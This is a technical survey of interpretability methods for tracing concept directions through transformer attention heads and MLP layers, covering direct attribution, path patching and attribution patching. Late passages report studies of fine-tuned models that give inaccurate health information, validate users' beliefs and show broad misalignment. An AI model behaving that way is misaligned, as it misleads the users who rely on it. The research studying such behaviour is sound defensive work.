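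Tallini and colleagues also rank heads without regard to length, scoring each head by how well the unembedding vectors of a few concept-related words can reconstruct its output. On film reviews, the top-ranked head in DeepSeek-7B matched "film", "movie" and "story", which describe the topic, not the sentiment. The second-ranked head matched "terrible", "great" and "wonderful". Even for the top head, the chosen words explained only 11% of its output.

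### Directions taken from the answer words

All of these methods need a direction, which usually comes from labelled texts. In *Circuit Fingerprints*, Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) get one from the answers instead. They run "Paris" and "Rome" through the model, each on its own, and take the difference between the two residual streams at the last layer. They then run a contrast pair, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and record the difference in each component's output between the prompts. After scaling the answer direction to length 1, they score each component by the dot product of its difference with that direction. The scores add up to the whole difference between the prompts along that direction.

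Saurez and colleagues map the direction back into each component's internal space, instead of mapping the component's internal output into the residual stream, and present this as a way to reduce noise. Both routes give the same dot product, so their score is ordinary direct attribution applied to the difference between two prompts. The new part is their choice of direction, which is surprising because at the last layer the residual stream at "Paris" mostly serves to predict the word after "Paris".

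The tests covered three tasks, including choosing the right name to complete a sentence and making verbs agree with their subjects. They measured how far the selected parts of the model fell short of the full model's performance, so zero is best. Across 11 combinations of model and task, the shortfall was between 0.01 and 0.13 for the method and between 0.00 and 0.05 for the better of two gradient-based methods, which did better every time. These results depend on a further step that adds each component's influence through later components, so they don't show how well the direct scores work alone.

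The same approach can find heads for a style. Saurez and colleagues took directions from instructions such as "Answer with joy" and measured how much each head in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct writes along them. An emotion classifier detected the intended emotion in 69.8% of answers when they steered through 25 heads, compared with 53.1% when they only gave the instruction. Steering did much better than the instruction for joy, sadness and surprise, but worse for disgust and much worse for anger (24.5% against 55.1%).

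### The last writer and the origin

The main limit of direct attribution is that it identifies the last component to write the concept along w, which may not be where the concept came from. In the toy model with "great" and "terrible", direct attribution gave all the credit to the MLP layer, even though that layer was converting information the attention head had brought in.

This kind of conversion is probably common. In a model that Oskin trained on the GPT-2 small design, three quarters of what each layer added to the stream was a fixed linear function of its input. A layer with a large direct attribution may therefore just be amplifying or rotating a signal that earlier layers produced. The sum also includes only outputs at the target token. If an attention head copies sentiment from the word "great" to the end of a review, the sum attributes that sentiment to the head and omits the components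 that processed "great" at its own position.

A component can also have a large direct attribution when later components erase most of its output. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) studies a four-layer model in which six heads in the third layer together remove about 91% of what one head in the first layer wrote. When the early head's output was hidden from these later heads, most of it stayed in the residual stream. Direct attribution lists the early head's contribution and the later heads' opposite contributions separately. If an early head adds 2.0 to a concept score and later heads erase 1.8 of it, the early head can still rank first, although only 0.2 of its contribution is left.

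Janiak and colleagues then wrote prompts to exploit this. One was about something in a cupboard, "either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". Direct attribution assigned the early head a sizeable part of the model's preference for "bottom" over "top". But when they fed that head unrelated text, its attribution stayed the same, so it could not have been responding to the cupboard prompt. The attributions of four other heads, also high on these prompts, changed sharply under the same test. They recommend averaging over varied prompts and checking the results with activation patching, which replaces a component's output and measures what changes.

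## Which earlier words did the concept come from?

Direct attribution at the end of a review may give most of the credit to one attention head. The head copied its contribution from earlier positions, and because its output is a sum over those positions, we can split the contribution again. At target token i, the head adds

w · (head output) = Σ a_ij · [w · (W_O W_V x̂_j)], summed over all positions j up to i

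to the concept score. As before, a_ij is the attention weight on position j, and x̂_j is the residual stream there after normalisation. The value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O are the two factors of the head's matrix W_OV. The number in square brackets is the value projection, which is how much position j would add to S if it received all of the head's attention. Kissane and colleagues use this split for sparse features and call it DFA by source position.

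Suppose the text is "The acting was great, and", the target is "and", and the head attends to only three positions:

| Source position | Attention weight | Value projection | Adds to S |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| "great" | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| comma | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.29 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.80 |

The word with the most attention contributes the least, so a heat map of attention weights would highlight the wrong word. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) was an early paper to point out that a head's output depends on the size of the vectors it adds up as well as on their weights.

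Attention weights and contributions differ greatly in real models. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Cirone, 2026) measured how much each position adds along the attention layer's own output, using that output's direction in place of w. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone explained 5.5% of the variance in these contributions. Leaving out the first token raised this to 44.9%, and multiplying each weight by the cosine between the position's vector and the output raised it to 83.4%.

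Many heads give the first token most of their attention even though it adds little. But Cunningham and Cirone found that its vector tends to point against those of the other tokens, and that the model's predictions got worse as they shrank this vector towards zero. A negative attribution to the first token can therefore be a real effect.

### A position is more than its word

In the example, the comma has the largest value projection, although a comma expresses no sentiment. This can happen because the head reads the residual stream at the comma, not the comma itself, and by the middle layers that stream may hold a summary of the clause before it.

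Tigges and colleagues found such summaries at commas, full stops and neutral nouns. On their template reviews, two heads in layer 7 of GPT-2 small write sentiment to the last occurrence of "movie". Later heads read sentiment from that position, as well as from the adjective and the verb. DFA would attribute part of the sentiment to "movie", though the word is the same in the positive and negative versions of the review.

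Other information collects in similar places. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) tried to reconstruct the preceding text from the vectors at a single token. Across several model families, this worked best at determiners, prepositions and punctuation marks, and worst at nouns and adjectives. Models seem to differ in whether they use the information at these positions. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) set the vectors at selected tokens to zero and checked whether the model could still answer a question. In layers 7 to 11 of GPT-2, keeping only the full stops and question marks was enough, and removing only those ruined the answers. In a Gemma model, keeping only the punctuation was enough at three layers, but it wasn't necessary at any of those three.

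The residual stream at the comma is also a sum, so we can split the value projection to check how much came from the comma's own embedding. If the embedding supplies 0.1 of the 2.9, heads and MLP layers added the other 2.8, and we have to trace further back.

### Tracing back through several heads

An attention head calculates its attention weights from the residual streams, so changing a word can change where the head attends as well as what it copies. Tracing the concept further back is simple only if the weights are constant, so researchers usually freeze them at their values from the actual run, as they do with normalisation.

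If we freeze the normalisation scale σ_j too, the head becomes a linear map from the source streams to S. The concept direction w at token i then corresponds to a new direction at position j,

w_j = a_ij · (W_O W_V)ᵀ w / σ_j

with the normalisation's learned weights folded into W_V. Apart from a constant, the head's term for position j is w_j · x_j. This is another concept score, at an earlier layer and token, so direct attribution can split it among the components that wrote to x_j. One of those may be an attention head, and we can then repeat the process.

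Kissane and colleagues built a tool for GPT-2 small that does this with sparse features, a method they call recursive DFA:

1. Choose a feature of an attention layer that is active at some token, and split its value by source position.
2. At a position with a large share, split the residual stream into sparse features, plus an error term for whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.
3. Choose one of these features and split it among the embedding, the earlier attention layers and the earlier MLP layers.
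4. Split the output of one of those attention layers into that layer's own features.
5. Choose one of them, treat its position as the new target, and return to step 1.

The recursion stops at MLP layers because they are nonlinear, so no fixed matrix maps a direction in their output back to one in their input. The tool reports only how much each MLP layer contributed.

One of their examples is "So Dave is a really good friend isn't", which the model should continue with "he". They traced a layer 10 feature that was active on the last token. The position of "is" contributed 0.52, "friend" 0.31 and "Dave" only 0.11, while the marker at the start of the text contributed −0.27. At "is", they picked a feature that responds to words after names and traced it back to attention layer 2, where they found a feature for words that come after "Dave". The model had therefore moved information about the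 name to "is" and from there to the last token, which a single split by source position would not have shown.

The trace covers only a small part of the signal, though. The feature they followed contributed 0.06 of the 0.52 that came from "is", less than half as much as the error term (0.13). The largest contributor to that feature was the MLP layer in layer 5, and the method cannot trace back any further. The example shows that a route through "is" exists, but not that it is the main one.

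### What freezing the attention leaves out

A head turns its raw attention scores into weights with the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. Positions therefore compete for attention. If we stop the head in the first example from attending to "The", its weight of 0.6 goes to the other two positions in proportion, giving "great" 0.75 and the comma 0.25. The head then adds

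0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 2.9 = 1.85

to S, compared with 0.80 before. DFA gives "The" an attribution of +0.06, yet its presence lowers the head's contribution by 1.05.

A frozen trace also can't show why the head attended where it did, which is sometimes the most important part. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues) gives the example of a multiple-choice question, where the model has to attend to one of the options and all the interesting logic is in how it selects that option. A frozen trace shows that the answer "B" came from option B, but not why the model attended to that option.

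To address this, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, break down the attention score itself. Before the softmax, the score is

s_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j

where i is the token that attends (the query side), j is the token it attends to (the key side), and W_QK is another matrix that the head learned. They write both streams as sums of sparse features, plus a bias and an error term. Multiplying out gives one term for each pair of a query feature and a key feature, and the terms add up to the score. They then sort the pairs by size.

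A few pairs can account for much of a score. Kissane and colleagues earlier applied the same idea to one route between heads in GPT-2 small. Eight pairs explained 62% of the variance in scores across 100 prompts.

Kamath and colleagues used their method on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one test, they asked the model either whether a banana is yellow or whether it is red, and told it to answer yes or no. In both cases, the features behind the answer received strong input from the word "banana", and differences in that input didn't explain why the answers differed. The clear difference was in which heads carried the input. One set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another set when they clashed. "Yellow" and "banana" together raised the scores of the first set and lowered those of the second, while "red" and "banana" did the reverse. When the researchers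 added a "red" feature and suppressed a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

When used to trace a truth direction, DFA could identify "banana" as the source for both the true statement and the false one, because the comparison with the colour happens in the attention scores.

The method can also explain attention to a seemingly irrelevant word. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head that attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in a remark about having a laugh. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied Zambia features to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. The largest term in the later head's attention score paired an Ivory Coast feature with a Zambia feature. This head seems to respond to a place that doesn't fit with the others. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast"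 with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries, the median weight was 0.27, so the effect extended to other countries but was usually weaker than in the original sentence.

These explanations have several gaps:

- They explain the score at one position, but the attention weight also depends on the scores everywhere else. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms for every position, but they still have to look for the important negative ones by hand.
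- Error terms can hide the next step. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads attended to a "correct answer" feature on 1945, but error terms obscured how the model had worked out that 1945 was correct.
- Many models also rotate the query and key vectors according to their positions in the text, and Kamath and colleagues leave this positional information aside.
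- An explanation of one prompt may not generalise. Luger and colleagues studied a head that links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Its attributions on single examples suggested that it handles every year from 1000 to 1999, but when they tried each year, it attended strongly only up to 1986.

### Including the competition between positions

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) explains the attention weight after the softmax. Its method, ACC++, refines attention-causal communication (ACC). It needs one forward pass and no trained SAE.

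For a given head and pair of tokens, ACC++ first splits the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components. It then uses a singular value decomposition to write the head's matrix as a sum of simple parts,

W_QK = Σ σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

where each u_k is a direction on the query side, v_k is the matching direction on the key side, and σ_k is the strength of the match. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. ACC++ estimates how much each candidate raises the attention weight by adding up gradients as all the scores grow from zero to their actual values. It removes the candidates with the highest estimates one at a time, recalculating the weight after each, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals are the explanation. To build a graph for the whole prompt, ACC++ repeats this for the attention heads that sent those signals.

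Working with the attention weight, rather than the scores, avoids crediting a component for score changes that don't affect attention. If a component adds 2 to the score of every position, it appears as a large positive term in each score but doesn't change the attention weights, so ACC++ gives it no credit.

Franco and colleagues tested this on sentences such as "While Ann and Tom were cooking, Tom handed a spoon to", where the model should choose "Ann". ACC++ produced much smaller graphs than ACC:

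| Model | Connections, ACC | Connections, ACC++ | Signals judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

The last column is based on a lenient test. A language model wrote a short description of each signal from its strongest examples, and the signal counted as interpretable if a judge model found that the description fitted those examples significantly more often than random text. Even so, more than two thirds of the signals in the largest of the three models failed. There is better evidence that the signals matter to the model, because removing them often changed its performance on the task, and by more than removing random signals did.

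The graphs also show that one head can attend to the right name in response to different signals. In GPT-2 small, when the right name was the second of the two, four heads marked it with a signal that the language model labeled "second item in a parallel pair". A later head attended to the name because of this mark and copied it to the output. When the right name came first, that later head relied on more general signals about sentence structure. In Pythia-160M, the graphs depended more on the wording of the sentence than on the order of the names. An explanation from one template may therefore fail on another, even within the same model.

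ACC++ explains why heads attend but not what they copy, so tracing a concept score would also require DFA. A lower threshold gives a larger graph. Franco and colleagues set the threshold at 1.5 to 2.5 times the average attention weight by looking at the distribution of weights.

Like recursive DFA, ACC++ can't trace a signal back through an MLP layer. When Gemma-2-2B named the capital of the state containing Dallas, a head in layer 18 attended to "Dallas" and brought "Austin" to the last word of the prompt. The trace showed that the head did this because of a signal the layer 17 MLP wrote at that last word, but it didn't show which earlier components caused the MLP to write the signal.

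## How does path patching find the indirect routes to a concept?

A trace with frozen attention stops at MLP layers and doesn't show why a head attends where it does. Patching solves both problems by rerunning the model with one part changed and measuring how much S changes.

### Patching a whole component

Activation patching starts from a contrast pair. Run the model on both prompts and store every component's output. Then run the positive prompt again, but give one component the output it had on the negative prompt, and let everything after it recompute. Researchers usually report the result as a share of the gap between the prompts:

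effect = (S₊ − S_patched) / (S₊ − S₋)

This value, the component's total effect, is 0 if the swap did not change the score and 1 if the score fell to its negative-prompt level.

In the toy model with "great" and "terrible", patching either the attention head or the MLP layer gives an effect of 1. These equal effects don't show that the head acts through the MLP layer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends path patching for such cases, because patching whole components can't distinguish a direct connection between two components from one that runs through a third.

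### Patching a single route

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching. It changes a component's output only where one chosen later component, the receiver, reads it. They measured the effect on a score for output words. With the concept score instead, the algorithm is:

1. Run both prompts and store every component's output.
2. Choose a sender and a receiver. Run the positive prompt with the sender's output from the negative prompt, while holding the other components at their positive-prompt values. Record the input that reaches the receiver.
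3. Run the positive prompt once more with the sender back to normal. Give the receiver the recorded input, let it and everything after it recompute, and read S.
4. Repeat for the other senders. Make those that moved S the most the next receivers, and return to step 2.

In the first round, the receiver is the target itself, so step 2 already gives the new score. In the toy model, where the positive review scores 3.5, the routes give:

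| Route changed | New S | Fall in S |
|---|---|---|
| Head → target | 3.5 | 0 |
| MLP layer → target | 0.5 | 3 |
| Head → MLP layer → target | 0.5 | 3 |

The first round finds the MLP layer, and the second finds the head behind it.

This depends on what step 2 holds fixed. Wang and colleagues froze only the other attention heads and recomputed the MLP layers, so their "direct" routes can pass through MLP layers. Under that rule, the toy head would have a direct effect of 3, and the trace could miss the conversion in the MLP layer. Freezing the MLP layers too, and treating them as possible receivers, is better for tracing a concept. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) doesn't freeze any other components, and it notes that its scores therefore don't show that two heads communicate directly.

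### The first round is direct attribution

Suppose a component adds c₊ to the target's stream on the positive prompt and c₋ on the negative one. If everything else is frozen, changing its direct route to the target gives

S_patched = w · (x − c₊ + c₋) = S₊ − w · (c₊ − c₋)

The fall in S is w · (c₊ − c₋), which is the component's direct attribution on the positive prompt minus its direct attribution on the negative one. The two stored runs give this number for every component, so the first round needs no patching. The equality is exact if the probe reads the raw residual stream, but if the stream is normalised, it holds only when σ is frozen.

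*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures direct effects on output words by making the same swap in the final stream, just before the last normalisation. It subtracts these from the total effects to get the indirect effects.

This equivalence is easy to overlook. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), Wang, Zhang and colleagues looked for the heads behind six emotions in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They removed one head at a time and measured the change in the score along an emotion direction, reasoning that heads, unlike neurons, need a causal test. But they read the score in the head's own layer, right after the attention output joins the stream, so no later component could respond. The change is therefore exactly −w · c, and a single ordinary run would have given the same ranking. In another test, they nudged the stream at one layer and measured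 how far the final state moved along a reference emotion direction, which does include indirect routes.

Some indirect routes don't need patching either. If we freeze a head's attention and normalisation, the traced-back direction w_j from the previous section gives the same result as patching for the content the head copies.

### Working backwards

A head's queries, keys and values can each be a separate receiver, so path patching can show whether a sender changes where the head attends or what it copies.

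Wang, Variengien and colleagues used path patching to study how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their second prompts replaced the names with three unrelated ones. In the first round, they found late heads that attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. They then took the queries of these heads as receivers and found four earlier heads that steer the late heads' attention away from "John". A frozen trace would have missed these four. In further rounds, they found heads that detect that "John" appears twice. Their full explanation has 26 heads in seven groups.

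Following only the strongest senders keeps the search manageable. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers, and a signal can pass through or around each one. Even at a single token position, there are 2²⁴ (about 17 million) possible routes. *APP* (2025) automates the search by treating every head as a receiver if its influence passes two thresholds. The thresholds are stricter for senders further from the receiver, so *APP* could miss an early head that acts directly on a late one.

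The search can also miss routes because other heads compensate. When Wang, Variengien and colleagues removed the heads that copy the name, backup heads copied it instead. Step 3 recomputes everything after the receiver, so this self-repair can make an important route look weak.

Another difficulty is that a head can have several functions. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) split the matrices of heads and MLP layers into orthogonal directions and report that single heads, including the name-copying ones, combine several functions along different directions. Swapping a head's whole output therefore changes everything in it that differs between the prompts. Swapping only the part along one direction is more precise, but for an indirect route that direction need not be w. In the toy model, the head's signal is at right angles to w.

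Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes. They rewrite the model so that each route has its own copy of the input. A model with two layers, f₀ and f₁, becomes

output = x₀ + f₀(x₁) + f₁(x₂ + f₀(x₃))

where all four copies are normally the same text. To test the claim that the route through both layers doesn't matter, we put a different text into x₃ only and check that the output stays the same.

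Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied path patching to induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated phrase. If "Newport Folk" has already appeared in a text, for example, an induction head raises the probability of "Folk" after the next "Newport". In the standard account, one head marks each token with the token before it, and a later head uses that mark to find what to copy. In a two-layer model without MLP layers, the routes in this account explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's prediction error. Adding routes, including some that carry information from several recent tokens, raised this to 73.5%. A high percentage doesn't mean the list of routes is complete. As the researchers point out, if many components support the same answer and the majority decides, any majority of them is enough to reproduce it.

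### What changes when the metric is a concept score

*Observable Propagation* (2023) also uses path patching to measure a dot product, that of a chosen vector with the model's output scores for all words. S is read at the target layer instead, so the run can stop there and no later component can appear in the trace. The concept also doesn't have to correspond to any particular word.

Measuring a patch's effect against a concept direction is useful for open-ended text. In *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied how a model describes emotional images. They argue that a score for the next word can't capture emotion, because the tone of the whole passage conveys it. They made contrast pairs by using an image generator to neutralise emotional pictures, and took the average difference in the residual stream as the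 emotion direction. Then they patched earlier heads one at a time and measured the cosine between this direction and the output of a later attention layer.

Their metric differs from S in two ways. It uses one attention layer's output instead of the whole stream, so it leaves out whatever earlier heads wrote directly to the stream. It also uses the cosine, so it can fall even when nothing has removed the emotion. If w = (1, 0) and a patch changes the output from (3, 0) to (3, 4), the dot product is still 3 but the cosine falls from 1 to 0.6.

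S doesn't show whether the model uses the concept. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, tested this for the expertise of the other speaker in a dialogue, which the text never states. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe at layer 8 picked the right one of four expertise levels 79% of the time. They then took dialogues that differed in one speaker's expertise and added the difference in their activations at a chosen layer. Doing this at layer 8 closed 1% of the gap in a probe's reading at the last layer, while doing it at layer 36 closed 86%. Late patches also changed about a third of the model's five most likely next words, while patches at layer 8 changed almost none.

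The layer 8 signal at that position therefore seems to have little effect on the output. The model may still use information about expertise, because later heads could collect it again from other tokens. The evidence comes from only 28 dialogues and one model. The probe was close to chance by layer 40, so the last-layer reading may be unreliable, although a check without a probe showed a similar rise between early and middle layers.

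### Computing a signal or passing it on

Patching gives a high score to any component that a signal depends on, whether the component computed the signal or just moved it. Well-chosen contrast pairs can sometimes distinguish these cases. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) studied how Llama-2-7B recognises a word split into two tokens. Its metric was the cosine between the late-layer stream at the second token and the stream for the same word as a single token.

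The model recognises "poor" from "po" and "or", but mostly fails to recognise "error" from "err" and "or". The second piece is the same in both, so the difference must come from the first piece, through attention. Across 6,409 such pairs, patching the second layer's attention output from the successful word into the failed one closed 53% of the gap. In pairs that share the first piece, such as "fo-lder" and "fo-od", patching this attention output closed only 1%, while patching the same layer's MLP output closed 53%. Attention carries information about the first piece, and the MLP layer combines it with the second.

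The study also shows that patching senders one at a time can underestimate their combined effect. One head closed 17% of the gap by itself and two others together closed 7%, but all three together closed 39%.

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish components that compute a signal from those that relay it by swapping weights instead of activations. They give the same prompt to a base model and a version trained to follow instructions, then copy one head's or neuron's weights from the trained model into the base model. They measure the cosine between the stream at a chosen layer and an instruction direction, which is the average difference between the trained model's streams with and without the instruction. The score is the share of the two models' gap in this cosine that the copied weights close.

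A neuron whose own new weights compute the signal should score high, but a head that only relays it should score low because the rest of the base model doesn't produce the signal. Activation patching between the same two models can't tell the neuron from the head, since it copies the head's output with the signal already in it.

The two methods gave quite different rankings. For an instruction to answer in capital letters, activation patching on Llama-3.2-3B mostly found heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mostly found neurons in the early layers. Removing a few of the heads sharply reduced performance on the task, but restoring the neurons in the base model recovered much more of that performance than restoring the heads, which recovered little. This fits the idea that the neurons produce the signal and the heads gather it.

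Sun and colleagues also traced the neurons that supply the top 20 heads from activation patching. On average, 34–37% of these neurons matched those from weight patching, depending on the model. This overlap is weaker support because the tracing score and the gradient estimate used to screen neurons both multiply the same weight changes by a gradient. The gradient estimate matched exact weight patching on 80% of the top 1,000 neurons in the 3-billion-parameter model, but only 49% in a 13-billion-parameter one.

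Swapping one component at a time can also miss changes that only work together. If training created a two-step computation, the new weights for either step may do nothing without the other, so both would score close to zero.

More importantly for tracing concepts, weight patching explains only what changed between two models. If the base model already represents sentiment as strongly as the trained one, the method can't show which components compute it. Comparing the trained model with a checkpoint from before it learned the concept might work, provided the same direction is meaningful in both. Sun and colleagues found reliable directions for only six types of instruction, and say that other uses still need testing.

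## When can one gradient replace many patching runs?

Patching needs a separate run for every component tested, which is often practical for attention heads. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) patched all 16 heads in every layer before its target, one at a time, and measured how far each patch turned the residual stream towards a direction linked to misaligned behaviour. In a 36-layer model, that takes fewer than 600 runs per prompt. Patching neurons is much harder because there are so many of them. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that a 1,024-token prompt has 2.7 billion neuron-token combinations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

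Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which calculates how fast S changes with each number inside the model. Nanda introduced the method in *Attribution Patching* as a quick way to find components worth patching properly. For GPT-2 XL and a 100-token prompt, Nanda estimated that patching every head at every position would take about 30,000 times as much compute.

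### From a patching run to a gradient

Let c₊ and c₋ again be a component's outputs on the positive and negative prompts. If S were a linear function of c, the gradient would give the effect of replacing c₊ with c₋ without a new run:

S_patched − S₊ ≈ (c₋ − c₊) · ∇_c S

The first factor is the replacement value minus the current value, and ∇_c S is the gradient of S with respect to c on the positive prompt. Nanda applied this mainly to scores for output words but noted that S can also be an activation in the middle of the model. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses it this way, with a sparse feature's vector as the direction. In that paper, a small set of heads had high scores for features about spatial relations, and some of them recurred across related features.

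The target's stream x contains c itself and the outputs of later components, which may depend on c. Differentiating S = w · x therefore gives

∇_c S = w + Σ_k J_kᵀ w

where k runs over the later components up to the target layer. The matrix J_k describes how k's output at the target token changes with c, counting every route between them. If we multiply the first term by the change in c, we get w · (c₋ − c₊), which is the difference in direct attribution. The other terms estimate the indirect effects. A component at an earlier token has only these other terms, because it adds nothing to the target token's stream itself.

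In the toy model with "great" and "terrible", the gradient at the attention head on the positive review is (1, 1.5). The 1 comes from w, and the 1.5 comes from the MLP layer, which turns the second entry into the first. The head's output is (0, 2). Replacing it with (0, 0) gives an estimated change in S of −3, which is correct. Replacing it with the negative review's output, (0, −2), gives an estimate of −6, but S actually falls by only 3 because the MLP layer adds nothing once its input drops below zero.

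The estimate also depends on which run supplies the gradient. On the negative review, the MLP layer is off, so the gradient is (1, 0). The estimated effect of patching in the head's positive output is then zero, although the actual patch would raise S by 3.

Because the estimate is linear, a layer's estimate is the sum of its heads' estimates, and a head's total is the sum of its estimates over token positions. Estimates for components in different layers don't add up this way, because one component may act through the other. The gradient can also score individual connections between components, as in Syed, Rager and Conmy's *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. For a concept score S, each connection's estimate is the change in the sender's output multiplied by the gradient of S at the receiver's input. This approximates path patching for every pair at once.

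### What could raise a concept and what did

Researchers use gradients to estimate the effect of adding more of a feature or of removing it. For a sparse feature with vector d, d · ∇S is how fast S would rise if we added more of the feature. Multiplying by the feature's current activation a gives a (d · ∇S), an estimate of how much S would fall if we removed the feature. For example, a feature with d · ∇S = 0.8 that is inactive on the prompt could raise S but contributed nothing, while one with d · ∇S = 0.1 and an activation of 5 contributed about 0.5. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) explains that d · ∇S is better for choosing features to steer with, and a (d · ∇S) is better for explaining what happened.

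Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, used the bare gradient to study how a chat model decides to refuse a request. Earlier work had found that many open models refuse by way of a single direction. Deleting it from the residual stream stops refusals, and adding it causes them. Lee and colleagues fitted this direction in Gemma-2-2B-IT as a difference of means, and took as their target the score at layer 15 and the last token of the prompt. They then calculated the gradient with respect to the layer 5 stream at each prompt token and ranked sparse features by

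Σ_t d_i · ∇S_t

where d_i is the vector of feature i and ∇S_t is the gradient at token t.

They wrote three harmless prompts by hand, choosing requests close to the border between compliance and refusal. The model answered all three normally. Then they added one of the top features to the layer 5 stream, only at the prompt's tokens and usually at the highest activation recorded for that feature.

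| Request | Some of the top features | Answer after adding one of them |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy for hugging a person | Sexual content, sexual violence, domination | Refused to produce sexually explicit content |
| A lab experiment on a new bacterium | Death, infectious disease, apocalypse | Refused because of a "potentially dangerous pathogen" |
| Getting a client to pay for a service | Scam, hiding, fake | Refused to explain how to scam people |

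The last column describes the answers for sexual content, infectious disease and scam. The features with the most negative scores for the hugging prompt had friendly meanings, such as social gestures, farewells and greetings.

The wording of the refusals changed to match the feature that the researchers added, which suggests that these features change how the model interprets the request. Without that match, the wording would be weak evidence, because a model can make up a justification after it has already begun to refuse. Lee and colleagues also measured S directly and found that the top features for the hugging prompt moved it more than randomly chosen features did. The effect peaked at strengths of about 10 to 30.

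A stricter control would add features that sound harmful but have a low gradient. Adding a strong "scam" feature to a question about money might cause a refusal regardless of the feature's gradient rank. If so, the gradient would have done little more than pick out relevant topics.

The study also doesn't show how refusals normally arise, because the model complied with all three prompts. Lee and colleagues call the prompts very cherry-picked. They expect the features to be less interpretable for prompts further from the border, and they think the results are sensitive to phrasing. They chose layer 5 arbitrarily, and summing over tokens hides which words mattered.

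Dupre la Tour and Mossing, who work at OpenAI, include the activation, because they wanted to know which features had caused a particular answer. Their target is the model's output, not a concept direction. They take an answer that the model itself wrote and calculate its log-loss L, which is lower when the model finds the answer more likely. The attribution of feature i at prompt token t is

−(g_t · d_i) ((a_t − ā) · d_i)

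where g_t is the gradient of L, a_t is the activation vector at that token and ā is the average activation over many prompts. This estimates how much L would rise if the model's activation along d_i went back to its average. They average over the prompt's tokens and subtract the same quantity for a second answer to the same prompt, one without the behaviour of interest. To trace a concept score instead, we would replace L with S and reverse the sign. The second answer would no longer have a role, because S depends only on the text up to the target token, so we would need a contrasting prompt.

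They tried this on two misbehaving models, using a dictionary of about 2 million features. The first model had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more broadly. The second sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. Using 35 pairs of good and bad answers from the first model and 148 from the second, they selected the top 100 features by attribution for each. For comparison, they selected another 100 by how much their activations differed between the misbehaving model and a well-behaved one. In both cases, more of the features chosen by attribution could steer a model towards or away from the behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

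The same feature ranked first for both models. It responds to angry political argument, and the researchers named it "provocative". Adding it to a well-behaved model increased misaligned answers by 53% in one test and undesirable validation by 40% in the other. These steering tests confirm that the feature can cause the behaviours, but they are less direct evidence that it caused the original answers. Testing that directly would require removing the feature from the misbehaving models on the same prompts.

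### Where the straight line fails

Lee and colleagues suspected that saturation would make their method work poorly on prompts the model already refuses. If the refusal score is near its ceiling, a small change to the activations hardly affects it, so every gradient is close to zero, even for the features that caused the refusal.

Attention weights are especially prone to this problem. Suppose a head at the end of a review splits its attention between "great" and a comma. The raw attention score of "great" is 6 higher than the comma's, so the softmax gives "great" a weight of 0.998. The value projections are 2 for "great" and 0 for the comma, so the head adds about 2 to S. Patching only the head's key at "great", the vector that determines how much attention the word attracts, lowers the difference in raw scores from 6 to −1. The weight falls to 0.269, and S falls by 1.46.

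The gradient gives a very different answer. When only one score changes, the softmax is an S-shaped curve with slope p(1 − p), where p is the attention weight. At p = 0.998 the slope is about 0.0025, so the estimated fall is

7 × 0.0025 × 2 ≈ 0.03

which is about 40 times too small. Patching in the other direction, starting from p = 0.269, gives an estimated rise of 2.75, which is almost twice the true value. Overestimates like this are less harmful than underestimates, because a follow-up patch will reveal them. If the estimate is close to zero, nobody may ever test the component.

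The gradient can also miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, as Kramár and colleagues describe. Suppose patching a head directly lowers S by 2.0, but later components respond by raising it 1.6, so the total effect is −0.4. If the gradient overestimates the later response by 25%, giving +2.0, the estimated total is zero. Concept scores are vulnerable to this error because later heads sometimes erase most of what an earlier head wrote, as in the four-layer model that Janiak and colleagues studied.

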